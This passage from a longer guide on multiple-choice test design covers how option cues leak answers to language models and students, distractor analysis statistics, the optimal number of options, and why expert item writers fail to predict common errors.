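Balepur, Desai and Rudinger use one item to show how reading a model's reasoning can lead to a repair. The stem is "An exothermic reaction could best be demonstrated with a", and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. An exothermic reaction gives out heat, so the key is the car engine, which burns fuel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine without the stem because the other three things belong in a kitchen.

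This breaks the rule that options should belong to the same category. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which also burns fuel. The model then picked the glass bottle as the outlier, because the other options involved heating or preserving food, and got the item wrong.

The model still picked the odd one out, but that was now a distractor. A test-taker who uses this strategy will therefore get the item wrong, which is better than getting it right. A single wrong answer doesn't prove that the item can't be answered from its options alone, since random guessing would be wrong three times in four. Checking this would take several attempts with the options in different orders, and preferably several models.

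Replacing distractors can also easily bring the cue back. A teacher who thinks the glass bottle is too weak a distractor might replace it and the frying pan with a kettle and a microwave oven. All four options would then be kitchen appliances, but the gas stove would be the only one that doesn't run on electricity.

Guttman and Schlesinger's method, which worked for vernalisation, gives a sturdier set. A student has to know that an exothermic reaction is a chemical change and that it gives out heat. Varying both features produces four options:

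Which of these is an exothermic chemical reaction?

A. Burning methane  
B. Freezing water  
C. Melting ice  
D. Mixing baking soda with vinegar

Freezing water gives out heat but isn't a chemical reaction. Baking soda and vinegar do react, but the mixture gets colder. Melting ice isn't a reaction and takes in heat. Two of the four options are reactions and two give out heat, so no option is the odd one out. A clever test-taker might still guess that the question is about heat and chemical change, but would then have to guess which of the four combinations it asks for.

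### Options that are right elsewhere

Another way to stop test-takers from spotting the key is to make every option the key to some question. A teacher can do this by hand. The earlier item about who was British prime minister when the Second World War began has Chamberlain, Churchill, Baldwin and Attlee as options. A second item with the same options could ask who was prime minister when Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the key would be Churchill. A student who always picks the most famous name will get one of the two right, as will one who always picks Chamberlain.

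School exams in which students fill gaps in a text often use one list of options for all the gaps, so most of the wrong options for one gap are right for another. *SCDE* (Kong, Gangal and Hovy, 2020) collects nearly 6,000 passages from such exams, each with about five missing sentences and seven candidates. Only two of the seven fit none of the gaps. A student who could spot both without reading the passage would improve the chance of filling a given gap correctly only from one in seven to one in five. A classifier trained to spot them without the passage had an F1 score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect, while calling every sentence a distractor would have scored about 0.42.

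*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) applies the idea to existing benchmarks by pooling the options of a group of questions. On RACE, a set of reading questions, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 89.7% in the usual format and 74.5% with pooled options, while the stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 96.3% to 92.9%. Some of the drop comes from having more options to choose among. Pooling can also give a question a second correct answer, because an option written for one question may answer another. The researchers had three models look for such answers and flagged a question when two of them found one. Where a benchmark had enough questions about each text, they first removed the questions that two of three models could answer without the text.

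### Dropping the items that leak

Dropping leaking items is quicker than rewriting them, but it protects only against test-takers no better than the one that found the leaks. Ovcharov dropped every Ukrainian item on which Haiku picked the key at least five times out of eight, which left 8,128. Haiku's score without the questions fell to 20.4% on the remaining items, partly because the filter had removed items it got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without the questions.

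Ovcharov tested 18 models from eight companies on the filtered set and subtracted what each could gain by favouring one answer position. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0, GPT-5.4 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.1. The other 14 were within about 3 points of chance, so a writer who screened the items with any of them would have concluded that the items were clean. Screening should therefore use the strongest model available and be repeated when a much stronger one comes out. WMDP-Bio Robust probably has the same weakness, because its makers used three models that are now far from the strongest.

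Ovcharov also tried rewriting the distractors, which brought the score without the question down to 16.8%. This is far below the 25% expected by chance, so the new distractors look more like correct answers than the key does. That flaw seems less exploitable than the original leak, though Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable. A test-taker who knew to avoid the most tempting option and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%.

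LEXam, which comes from law exams, was the only legal benchmark in the study whose options didn't give away the answers. Its four-option items list several numbered statements in the stem and offer options such as "i and iii". Without the stem, these options have no legal content, and models scored at chance. However, the format closely resembles options that combine other options, which, according to Downing, generally make a test worse.

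## Reading the responses and deciding how many distractors to keep

A writer can run all the checks described so far before anyone sits the test. After the test, the writer can count who chose each option. This shows which distractors worked, and sometimes that the option marked correct is wrong. Testing specialists call this distractor analysis, and its simplest form needs only a spreadsheet.

### Two items and 200 pupils

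Suppose 200 pupils sit a general school test. Rank them by total score, call the top 100 the stronger group and the bottom 100 the weaker group, and count how many in each group chose each option. These are the counts for two of the items:

| Option | Stronger 100 | Weaker 100 | Share of all 200 | Stronger minus weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item one: A (key) | 80 | 50 | 65% | +0.30 |
| B | 12 | 28 | 20% | −0.16 |
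| C | 7 | 18 | 12.5% | −0.11 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2.5% | −0.03 |
| Item two: A (key) | 40 | 45 | 42.5% | −0.05 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 32.5% | +0.25 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 15% | −0.10 |
| D | 5 | 15 | 10% | −0.10 |

Suppose item one is the subtraction item, 43 − 27, with the options 16, 24, 26 and 70. Its difficulty is 130/200, or 0.65, and its discrimination is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The last column shows the same difference for every option, which should be positive for the key and negative for the distractors.

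B and C work because both draw plenty of pupils, mostly from the weaker group. D does not work. Only five pupils chose 70, probably because it is larger than 43. The writer could delete D or replace 70 with 15, which would also stop the key from being the smallest number. But a teacher who wants to find the children who added instead of subtracting has a reason to keep 70.

Item two has a difficulty of 0.425 and a discrimination of −0.05. The small negative value could be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between groups of this size is about 7 percentage points. The result for option B is much harder to attribute to chance, because it drew 25 percentage points more of the stronger pupils than of the weaker ones, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

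When strong pupils prefer a distractor, the key may be wrong or the distractor may also be correct. The earlier item about the longest river in Turkey, with the Kızılırmak as the key and the Euphrates as B, could produce counts like these, since the pupils who choose the Euphrates may know the most geography.

Rescoring the item with B as the key gives a difficulty of 0.325 and a discrimination of 0.25. Accepting both A and B gives a difficulty of 0.75 and a discrimination of 0.20. Both results look acceptable, so the counts aren't enough to decide which scoring is right, and an expert has to reread the item.

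### The point-biserial correlation

Splitting the pupils into halves treats the best pupil and the hundredth alike. The point-biserial correlation uses everyone's exact score. For each option, it is the correlation between choosing that option (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the total score:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀)/*s* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

*M*₁ is the average score of those who chose the option, *M*₀ the average of everyone else, *s* the standard deviation of all the scores and *p* the share who chose the option. Suppose 40 pupils chose the option 24 and averaged 50 marks, the other 160 averaged 62.5, and the standard deviation is 15. Then *r* is −12.5/15 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or −0.33. The total score should leave out the item being analysed, because otherwise the mark for a correct answer raises the correlation for the key.

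Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott (2014), in *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility*, describe an item that failed this check. It gave eighth-graders a word whose meaning depends on which syllable is stressed, used it in a sentence, and asked what the word would mean with the stress on the other syllable. Only 18% chose the key, and choosing it correlated only 0.06 with the total score. Rewriting the item didn't help, and the correlation fell to −0.09.

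The point-biserial shrinks when few people choose an option. If the five pupils who chose 70 averaged 12.5 marks less than the rest, the same gap as for 24, their correlation would be only −0.13. A rarely chosen distractor can therefore have a weak correlation even if it mainly attracts weaker pupils.

A good distractor on a hard item can also have a positive correlation. Suppose the test-takers choose like this:

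| Option | Share who chose it | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 20% | 75 |
| B | 30% | 62 |
| C | 25% | 52 |
| D | 25% | 50 |

Those who chose B average 62, while everyone else averages about 58, so the correlation for B is positive. B still worked as a distractor, because those who chose it average 13 marks less than those who chose the key. The correlation is positive only because "everyone else" includes the people who chose C and D, who scored lower still.

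Attali and Fraenkel proposed comparing the students who chose a distractor with only those who chose the key. *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment* (Pan and Jiang, 2022) applied this method to 19 five-option items answered by 44,332 Chinese medical students. Option B in item two would still fail this comparison, since 45 of the 65 pupils who chose it are in the stronger group, compared with 40 of the 85 who chose the key.

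### Curves of choice against ability

If enough people take the test, the writer can divide them into five groups by total score and plot the share of each group that chose each option. The line for the key should rise from the weakest group to the strongest, and the lines for the distractors should fall. Pan and Jiang found nearly flat lines on five of their 19 items, which means that strong and weak students chose each option at similar rates.

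For some good distractors, the line rises and then falls as ability increases. A child who answers 26 to 43 − 27 has half learned to borrow, while a child who answers 24 hasn't borrowed at all. So 26 may be most common among children of middling ability.

The nominal response model, which Darrell Bock published in 1972, can describe such lines. Ludewig and colleagues fitted this model, which has a slope *a* and an intercept *c* for each option, to children's choices of synonyms. In *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) explain that one can think of the model as describing a student who has some degree of preference for each option and picks the one they like most.

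With invented slopes and intercepts, the subtraction item might look like this, where 0 is average ability:

| Option | *a* | *c* | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (key) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6% | 22% | 55% | 82% | 94% |
| 24 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 55% | 45% | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| 26 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 15% | 22% | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| 70 | −1.0 | −1.7 | 25% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

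The line for 26 peaks in the middle because its slope lies between those of the other options. Among the weakest children, 24 is more than three times as common as 26, but among fairly strong ones 26 is more common. A child who chooses 26 is therefore probably better at subtraction than one who chooses 24, although both answers score zero.

Ordinary marking discards this information. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted an extended version of Bock's model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. Knowing which wrong option a language model preferred roughly doubled the information that an average item gave about that model's ability. On one science item whose correct answer was "the Sun", for example, choosing "Saturn" was a sign of partial knowledge. The language models ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest available,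 so the gain may be smaller in a group of test-takers with similar ability.

Teachers can also use the model to look for misconceptions. Segado and colleagues fitted a version with several dimensions of ability to about 10,000 students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory, the physics test whose distractors express common beliefs about motion. One dimension closely followed the total score. Thirteen others each involved a smaller set of distractors, and the two Segado and colleagues examined in detail match misconceptions physics teachers already knew about.

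Real lines can bend in ways that Bock's model can't reproduce. *An Information Manifold Perspective for Analyzing Test Data* shows an example from the Swedish university admissions test, a hard item whose key was C. The line for C has a bump among weak candidates, because the usual advice is to choose C if you have no idea. The model also needs a lot of data, since each four-option item has six free numbers to estimate. Five pupils who chose 70 are far too few to estimate the slope of that option, so for a class test the table of two groups is enough.

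### The 5% rule

The usual rule that a working distractor must attract at least 5% of test-takers does not adjust for how many people got the item wrong. Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2019), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, give the example of a five-option item that 82% of test-takers answer correctly. If the four distractors are equally good, each draws 4.5%, a quarter of the remaining 18%, and all four fail. When more than 90% answer correctly, at most one distractor can pass. Licensing exams consist largely of items that most candidates should get right, so their distractors can fail simply because the candidates are well prepared.

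Raymond and colleagues propose a threshold that depends on the item's difficulty *p*, the share who answer correctly:

threshold = 0.1 × (1 − *p*)

A distractor fails if fewer than one in ten of the people who got the item wrong chose it. When 82% answer correctly, the threshold is 1.8% of all test-takers, and all four distractors pass. When half answer correctly, it is the usual 5%. For item one it is 3.5%, so the distractor 70 still fails.

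The new rule is stricter than the 5% rule on hard items. For two items that only 36% and 44% of Pan and Jiang's students answered correctly, it rejected two distractors per item, while the 5% rule rejected one. But on the mostly easy licensing items that Raymond and colleagues studied, 35% of distractors failed the new rule, compared with 59% for the 5% rule.

Raymond and colleagues concede that any cut-off is arbitrary, but they don't discuss one weakness of theirs, which is that it doesn't adjust for the number of options. Four equally good distractors would each draw 25% of the wrong answers and pass easily, but nine would each draw 11% and only just pass, and more than ten would all fail. For items with many options, a writer could instead compare each distractor's share of the wrong answers with an even share.

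Another proposal is to lower the threshold to 1%. Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, argued for this in the Swiss medical graduation exams, where usually no more than 5% of candidates fail. If so few are badly prepared, a distractor can be useful without attracting many people. Their data support this. Candidates who chose distractors that drew less than 1% typically scored 7.6 points below the middle of the whole group, compared with 3.9 points for those who chose more popular ones. But each of these rare distractors attracted only a handful of the 600 or so candidates in a year, so the scores vary widely.

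No popularity threshold would reveal the problem in item two, where all three distractors pass easily, including B. Wolkowitz, Foley and Zurn (2023) warn in *A Method for Converting 4-Option Multiple-Choice Items* that the adjusted rule assumes the key is entirely right and the distractors entirely wrong. They suggest also looking at each option's discrimination.

In small classes, the thresholds don't mean much. In a class of 30, one pupil is 3.3% and two are 6.7%, so the 5% rule comes down to whether a second pupil chose the option. A distractor that would attract 10% of pupils in the long run will attract no more than one pupil in about 18% of classes that size. It makes more sense to keep the item and add up the counts over several years.

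### Three options or more

If some distractors are dead, a writer may not need three or four of them. The best-known study of this question, Michael Rodriguez's 2005 meta-analysis, combined the results of 27 articles spanning 80 years and recommended three options, the key and two plausible distractors. Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott report that going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by an average of 4.4 percentage points and discrimination by 0.03.

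Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* quotes the practical arguments from the meta-analysis. Items with two distractors take less time to write than items with three or four, and test-takers can answer more of these items in the same time, so a test can cover more of the course and give more reliable scores. Rodriguez also thought that only three plausible options are feasible in most cases.

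In 1964, Amos Tversky published a mathematical version of the argument about time. Suppose test-takers have time to read 120 options in all. With *m* options per item, they can answer 120/*m* items, and there are *m* raised to the power 120/*m* ways to fill in the answer sheet. Sixty two-option items and 30 four-option items both allow 2⁶⁰ ways, because 4³⁰ = 2⁶⁰. Forty three-option items allow 3⁴⁰, about ten times as many. With more ways to fill in the answer sheet, a test can, in principle, make finer distinctions between people. The number of ways is largest when *m* is *e*, or about 2.718, and the nearest whole number is three.

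Tversky assumed that the time an item takes is proportional to its number of options, but test-takers also have to read the stem and think. Rogausch and colleagues estimate that dropping a distractor saves at most four or five seconds per item, enough for three or four extra items an hour. Tversky's assumption is more realistic for a vocabulary test, where the options are most of the reading, than for a medical exam whose questions describe a patient in a paragraph.

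Rogausch and colleagues also simulated what would happen if the Swiss exams had fewer distractors. They took 250 five-option items from the 2005 exams and deleted the least popular distractor from each, then the second least popular. They had to guess what the candidates who had chosen a deleted option would have done instead, so they tried two extremes. In one, those candidates pick at random among the remaining options, and in the other, they all switch to the key. These are the results for internal medicine:

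| Distractors per item | Candidates who lost their option | Correct answers | Average discrimination | Reliability of a 100-item test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 78.9% | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| 3 | choose at random | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| 3 | switch to the key | 80.1% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | choose at random | 80.2% | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 2 | switch to the key | 82.8% | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well another test of the same kind would reproduce the scores. Removing one distractor hardly changed it. Removing two mattered only if everyone whose chosen option was removed would have picked the correct answer instead, which is unlikely. The results were similar in the other four exams.

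Using the time saved to add items would roughly make up for the small loss in reliability. If an hour holds 50 items, three or four more make the test about 7% longer. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with length, then gives 1.07 × 0.83/(1 + 0.07 × 0.83), or 0.84, the original value. So on exams like these, the main benefit of shorter items is less work for the writer.

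No students took the shortened Swiss exams, but other researchers have tested different numbers of options with real students. In *Item statistics derived from three-option versions of multiple-choice questions*, a physiology class at the University of California, Irvine, took exams in which each question appeared with three, four or five options, depending on the version. More options made questions slightly harder and improved one measure of discrimination a little, but not the point-biserial. The study concludes that going beyond three options has little advantage.

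Sometimes the distractor to remove is a popular one. Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott report a reading item on which 33% of pupils chose the key and 32% chose one distractor, whose correlation with the total score was only −0.11. After the item's writers removed that distractor, 68% chose the key and the item's correlation with the total score rose from 0.30 to 0.59. The writers may also have simplified the wording, so removing the distractor may not explain all of the improvement.

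### When more options are worth having

Raymond and colleagues favour four options. Only 13% of their 840 licensing items had three or more working distractors under the 5% rule, but 47% did under the adjusted rule. Part of the evidence for three options therefore depends on a threshold that easy items can hardly meet. They found little use for a fifth option, since the least popular distractor drew fewer than 1% of candidates on more than half of the items. These items had been carefully reviewed, and Raymond and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for tests teachers write.

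Wolkowitz and colleagues also point out that many ideas produce an even number of options. The item on vernalisation pairs cold or warmth with flowering or sprouting, which makes four options. Deleting any one distractor would leave some words appearing more often than others and bring back the cue that the repair removed. They therefore have subject experts check for such patterns before deleting an option, even one that is dead according to its statistics.

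In some subjects, it is possible to write plenty of good wrong answers. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (2018), in *A Simulation-Based Method for Finding the Optimal Number of Options*, started with a test that had eight options per item. They simulated removing the weak options and concluded that about five per item was best for that test.

The most common objection to three options is that they make guessing easier. By the formula from the first section, a student who knows 60% of the answers scores 70% on average with four live options and 73.3% with three. An exam board can raise the pass mark to compensate. Guessing alone also yields a higher score with three options, but Haladyna and Rodriguez, quoted by Wolkowitz and colleagues, say that "few testing programs are concerned with scores that low".

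That is reasonable for a licensing exam but less so for a new AI benchmark, whose makers often want items that today's models get wrong. A model that can answer 10% of the items without guessing scores 32.5% with four live options and 40% with three, so guessing accounts for more of its score when there are three. This is one reason some recent benchmarks have ten options, although extra options help only if they are live. Percentages are also not directly comparable between versions with different numbers of options.

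Letting the number of distractors vary between items is sensible, as Rogausch and colleagues recommend. The writer starts with every distractor that comes from a real error and has a written reason why it is wrong, then uses the responses to find and delete the weak ones. An item with two good distractors doesn't need a third just to match the other items.

### Without student responses

A new test has no responses to analyse, so the best substitute is a small trial with people like those who will take it. If none of *n* people choose an option, the share of all test-takers who would choose it is probably below 3/*n*, which is 10% for a class of 30 and 3% for 100 people. A small trial can show that a distractor is unpopular, but it gives little information about how well the item separates strong pupils from weak ones.

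The evidence for using language models in place of pupils is discouraging. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 models more than 1,000 items from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the share of students who had chosen it. The large models' probabilities were far more concentrated on one option than the students' choices were, so the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to fit the students' answers as closely as possible. A test writer who doesn't have students' answers can't make that adjustment.

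Even so, almost none of the models did better than a simple baseline that gives the key the same probability on every item and splits the rest evenly among the distractors, so they were little help in choosing distractors. They were somewhat better at predicting which items students find hard, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.56 on the most favourable set, but the correlation was negative on some fourth-grade history items. Newer models might do better, since larger models came closer to the students' choices, but a writer would have to check that against real responses.

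Song and Park use model probabilities for a different purpose, to audit benchmarks. Their measure, normalised residual entropy, shows how evenly a model spreads the probability that it doesn't give to its preferred answer. If a model gives its answer 70% and each of the other three options 10%, the measure is 1. If the other three get 28%, 1% and 1%, only one of them gets much probability, and the measure falls to about 0.27. A low value might be a sign of dead distractors.

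The measure is unreliable for single items because different models give different results. Song and Park ranked the items in each benchmark by the measure, once for each of six models. The average correlation between the rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09, depending on the benchmark. A distractor that doesn't work on one model may be the strongest alternative to the key for another. Song and Park therefore use the measure only to describe whole benchmarks.

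Even that use is doubtful, because the averages depend far more on the choice of model than on the choice of benchmark. The averages for the four benchmarks lie between 0.49 and 0.57, but on the same CommonsenseQA items, Google's Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.75 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B only 0.32.

Their other method, replacing the distractors with city names, is more useful for single items, although it misses most flaws. If models still reject the key, it may be wrong. One MMLU item asks for the probability of rolling a three with a die, and its key is "6-Jan" because a spreadsheet turned 1/6 into a date. Another asks for a biotic (living) factor that affects a population's growth, but its key is the destruction of the ozone layer, and the right answer, a sudden fall in the animals' food supply, is marked wrong. Someone could have found both errors by rereading the items, without any response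 data.

If the test is meant for AI models, a writer can analyse their answers in the same way as those of the 200 pupils. The models need to vary in ability, and each should see the options in several orders, because many models are biased towards certain positions. The writer can then sort the models into a stronger and a weaker group and look for items like item two, where the stronger ones tend to choose a distractor. An expert should check the key to those items first, but the models' agreement isn't enough reason to change it, because strong models may have learned the same wrong answer from the same texts.

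## Why experts find it hard

Test writers can see from response counts that a distractor has failed, but only after the test is over. Subject experts often don't foresee these failures, and their exams are full of wrong answers that hardly anyone chooses.

### How many distractors fail

Tarrant and colleagues studied 514 four-option items written by teachers on a nursing programme in Hong Kong and reviewed by a panel of the teachers' colleagues. Only 52.2% of the 1,542 distractors worked, and a tenth attracted nobody. All three distractors worked in 13.8% of the items, and none did in 12.3%. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* (Kilgour and Tayyaba, 2015) examined 480 five-option items from medical exams at Cardiff University. On average, 1.82 of the four distractors reached the usual threshold of being chosen by 5% of candidates, and all four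 did in only 34 items. In the Swiss graduation exams studied by Rogausch and colleagues, 68.3% of 2,948 distractors drew fewer than 5% of candidates. The problem also occurs outside health subjects. *How Many Options do Multiple-Choice Questions Really Have?* describes distractors that fail to distract in five question banks sold with marketing textbooks.

Easy items inflate these figures, as they did for the US licensing exams that led Raymond and colleagues to propose an adjusted threshold. The table compares those exams with the ones from Hong Kong, Cardiff and Switzerland:

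| Exams | Distractors per item | Average share of correct answers | Average share choosing each distractor | Distractors below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing, Hong Kong | 3 | 66% | 11.3% | 35% |
| Medicine, Cardiff | 4 | 68% | 8% | 55% |
| Medical licensing, US | 4 | 74% | 6.5% | 59% |
| Medical graduation, Switzerland | 4 | 78% | 5.5% | 68% |

More distractors fail when fewer test-takers answer wrongly. The Swiss writers may therefore be no worse than the Hong Kong teachers, even though the Swiss distractors failed nearly twice as often.

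The Hong Kong rate rises from 35% to 48% if it includes distractors that failed to draw mainly weaker students. Tarrant and colleagues identified these by comparing the top and bottom 27% of each class. Most classes had about 73 students, so each group had about 20. With groups this small, a distractor that really attracts 15% of weak students and 5% of strong ones would fail the comparison by chance about one time in five.

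Even under the adjusted threshold, more than a third of the US distractors failed, although the items had been extensively reviewed and trialled. At Cardiff, where about 270 students sat each paper, 17.8% of the distractors were never chosen. A distractor that nobody chooses can pass a threshold adjusted for difficulty only if almost everyone answers the item correctly.

### Spotting the weak options in advance

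Rogausch and colleagues tested whether experts can tell which distractors will fail. They recruited 37 experienced clinicians from two university clinics, the kind of people who write such exams, and gave each half of the 55 internal medicine items from 2005, with the correct answers shown. For each item, the clinicians picked the option they thought candidates would most easily recognise as wrong, and then the next most obvious one.

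A clinician scored a hit by ranking first a dead distractor, meaning one that fewer than 1% of candidates had chosen. On the 34 items with at least one dead distractor, the average hit rate was 64%, but some of those items had three or four, which made a hit likely even by guessing. On the 25 items with only one or two, the average was 52%. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time with one dead distractor and 50% with two. If these items had the same mix as the Swiss exams as a whole, guessing would produce about 35% hits, so the clinicians closed only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. On one item, only 10% of them found a dead distractor.

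Pooling the experts' opinions helped. Rogausch and colleagues treated the most common choice for each item as a panel's verdict, which was right on 16 of the 25 items (64%).

Their simulation of shorter exams suggests that the panel often failed to find the weakest distractor but usually picked a weak one. In one version, they deleted the distractor that the panel thought weakest from every item and assumed that everyone who had chosen it would switch to the key. The rise in correct answers then equals the share of candidates who had chosen the deleted option, which was 2.3%. Deleting the distractor that was actually least popular gave 1.2%, and deleting one at random would have given about 5.3%.

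A smaller test had similar results. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) reports that two professors, shown pairs of distractors from 60 questions, correctly identified which one more students had chosen in 71.7% of cases. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a language model trained for the task was right 70% of the time.

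Both tests were easier than writing an item because the options were already written. Rogausch and colleagues also suggest a reason for the misses that has little to do with the subject. Candidates use test-wiseness and hidden cues to reject options, but a clinician who knows the answer doesn't need them and may not notice them.

### The expert blind spot

Researchers on teaching use the term "expert blind spot", which they credit to Nathan and Petrosino (2003), for teachers' tendency to plan lessons around their own knowledge and overlook what students find difficult. A test writer with the same tendency would have trouble thinking of distractors, because it is hard to imagine believing something you have long known to be false.

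In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article published by the American Federation of Teachers, Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert describe how they measured how well teachers predict students' errors. They gave 20 multiple-choice items on physics and chemistry to 181 middle-school teachers and their 9,556 students. The teachers had to answer each item and name the wrong answer students would choose most often. One item asks what happened to the wax of a candle that has burned away. Only 17% of students chose the right answer, that it had turned into invisible gases, while 59% thought all the wax had melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder.

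On 12 of the items, a single distractor accounted for at least half of the wrong answers. The teachers, who had taught for more than 15 years on average, answered 82.5% of these items correctly but identified the most common wrong answer on only 42.7%, or about five of the 12. Guessing among the four distractors would have identified it 25% of the time.

When teachers knew the right answer, they named the students' favourite error about half the time (40.7% out of 82.5%). When they didn't know the answer, they almost never named that error, because most of them had chosen it as their own answer. A teacher who is wrong about the candle can accidentally supply an excellent distractor, but will mark it as the correct answer. Teachers therefore need to know the subject to foresee errors, but that knowledge isn't enough.

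*The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge* repeated the test with 29 biology items, 78 teachers and 2,749 students. The teachers knew 93% of the answers but predicted the most common error on only 31% of the items on average, barely better than guessing among four distractors. The paper also reports that the teacher had predicted the error in about 47% of cases, counting every student's answer to every item. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since no teacher's average was above 41%, but on either one the teachers missed the most common error more than half the time.

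Teaching experience doesn't seem to make it easier to predict students' wrong answers. Maries and Singh (2013), in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*, asked university teachers to name the most common wrong answer to each item of the Force Concept Inventory and compared their choices with the answers of about 900 students. The teachers did better than random guessing but missed many common difficulties, and the instructors with more teaching experience did no better than the others.

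All three studies show that experts often fail to foresee students' errors. They give less support to the idea that expertise is the cause, because nobody asked students to make the same predictions. A student who believes that the wax dripped down may have no idea that most classmates believe it too. Whatever the cause, the remedy for test writers is to collect wrong answers from students instead of trying to imagine them.

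### Subjects with few good errors

Writers may also run out of plausible wrong answers. After finding that few items had more than two working distractors, Haladyna and Downing suggested in 1993 that three options might be a "natural limit" for item writers in most circumstances.

The bare counts can't show a natural limit of two good errors, because easy items would produce the same pattern. The Hong Kong items are a better test. In 201 of them, exactly two of the three distractors worked, and on average about 59% of students got these items right. Split evenly, the remaining 41% would have given each distractor almost 14%. The third still failed, either because too few students chose it or because it didn't draw the weaker ones. That fits a natural limit of two good errors, but it would also happen if there were a third common error that the teachers hadn't thought of.

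Some questions clearly have only a few sensible options. Raymond and colleagues give the example of items that ask whether a quantity such as blood pressure rises, falls or stays the same. By contrast, known faulty methods lead children to at least five wrong answers to 43 − 27: 20, 24, 26, 36 and 70.

*Fixed or mixed*, by Zoanetti, Beaves and colleagues, describes the same difficulty among medical experts who wrote a test on monitoring babies' heartbeats before and during birth. The experts struggled to find a plausible third distractor for some items, and the search took up time in item-writing workshops, usually for little gain. Zoanetti and colleagues warn that requiring experts to add an option they would otherwise leave out also increases the risk that the option will be faulty. In their trial with about 1,400 practitioners, removing one distractor lowered discrimination on 31 of the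 60 items, so a third distractor was useful on about half of them.

### Strong distractors invite disputes

One item on the biology test asks about the nucleus of a cell. In trials, 68% of students chose the key, that it contains DNA. Three of the distractors come from confusing a cell's nucleus with an atom's: that protons and neutrons define it, that electrons define it, and that it has a positive charge. This is a clever idea, but only 14% of students chose any of the three, while 17% chose the fourth distractor, that the nucleus is in the centre.

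Students probably choose the option that puts the nucleus in the middle of the cell because textbook diagrams often show it there. A biologist would also be most likely to challenge this distractor. The nucleus does lie near the middle of many animal cells, and the option is wrong only as a general statement, because in mature plant cells a large fluid-filled compartment usually pushes the nucleus to one side. A cautious reviewer might well replace the option with a safer one, such as a fourth confusion with atoms, and the item would lose its best distractor.

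Experts may write weak distractors even when they can think of strong ones, to avoid writing an item with a second correct answer. They see more ways to defend a wrong answer than beginners do. A good student's protest is also more noticeable than an option that nobody chooses. The number of strong distractors that writers discard for fear of a second correct answer is unknown, because the usual studies look only at the options that writers kept.

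### Training, time and feedback

Few item writers have learned how to write good distractors. Tarrant and colleagues say that most of the Hong Kong teachers had minimal training, and they think this is typical of universities. If lack of training is the main problem, trained writers should produce distractors that work more often.

Little research has examined why experts find it hard to write good test items. Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, looked for studies of what helps or hinders item writers in medical schools. Only 13 of the 1,997 articles they found were relevant, and none investigated exactly why writing good items is difficult.

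One of the 13 studies, by Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002), compared trained writers with untrained ones by having reviewers rate 555 items from three American medical schools. Items by writers trained by the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) scored higher than the rest. The NBME had also trained the reviewers, so they may have favoured items in a style they knew. Karthikeyan and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because they define a good item as one that follows the guidelines. But an item can follow all the guidelines and still have distractors that nobody chooses.

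The largest training study that counted working distractors was done at King Saud University in Riyadh. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* (Abdulghani, Irshad and colleagues, 2017) covered 2,207 four-option items that 58 teachers wrote over three academic years. The university ran two one-day workshops a year, where teachers studied a checklist, wrote items in small groups and corrected them together. The examiners also discussed how students had answered each item and used the errors they found in the next year's workshops.

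| | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items whose three distractors all worked | 15.0% | 18.3% | 29.7% |
| Items with no working distractor | 30.0% | 27.8% | 18.4% |
| Items with writing flaws | 8.5% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| Average share of correct answers | 80.4% | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Students who passed | 88.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |

The improvement in the first two rows is large, but there was no control group and the items also became harder. Between the first year and the last, the average number of working distractors per item rose by 32%, from 1.27 to 1.68, and the share of wrong answers also rose by 32%, from 19.6% to 25.8%. Better distractors would produce both increases, because they make items harder. Harder questions with distractors of the same quality would too, because more wrong answers push more distractors over the 5% threshold. Average discrimination might have helped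 to separate the two explanations, but it hardly changed (0.38 in the first year and 0.37 in the last).

Items with writing flaws were no more likely than others to have dead distractors, so if the distractors did improve, learning to avoid flaws probably wasn't the reason.

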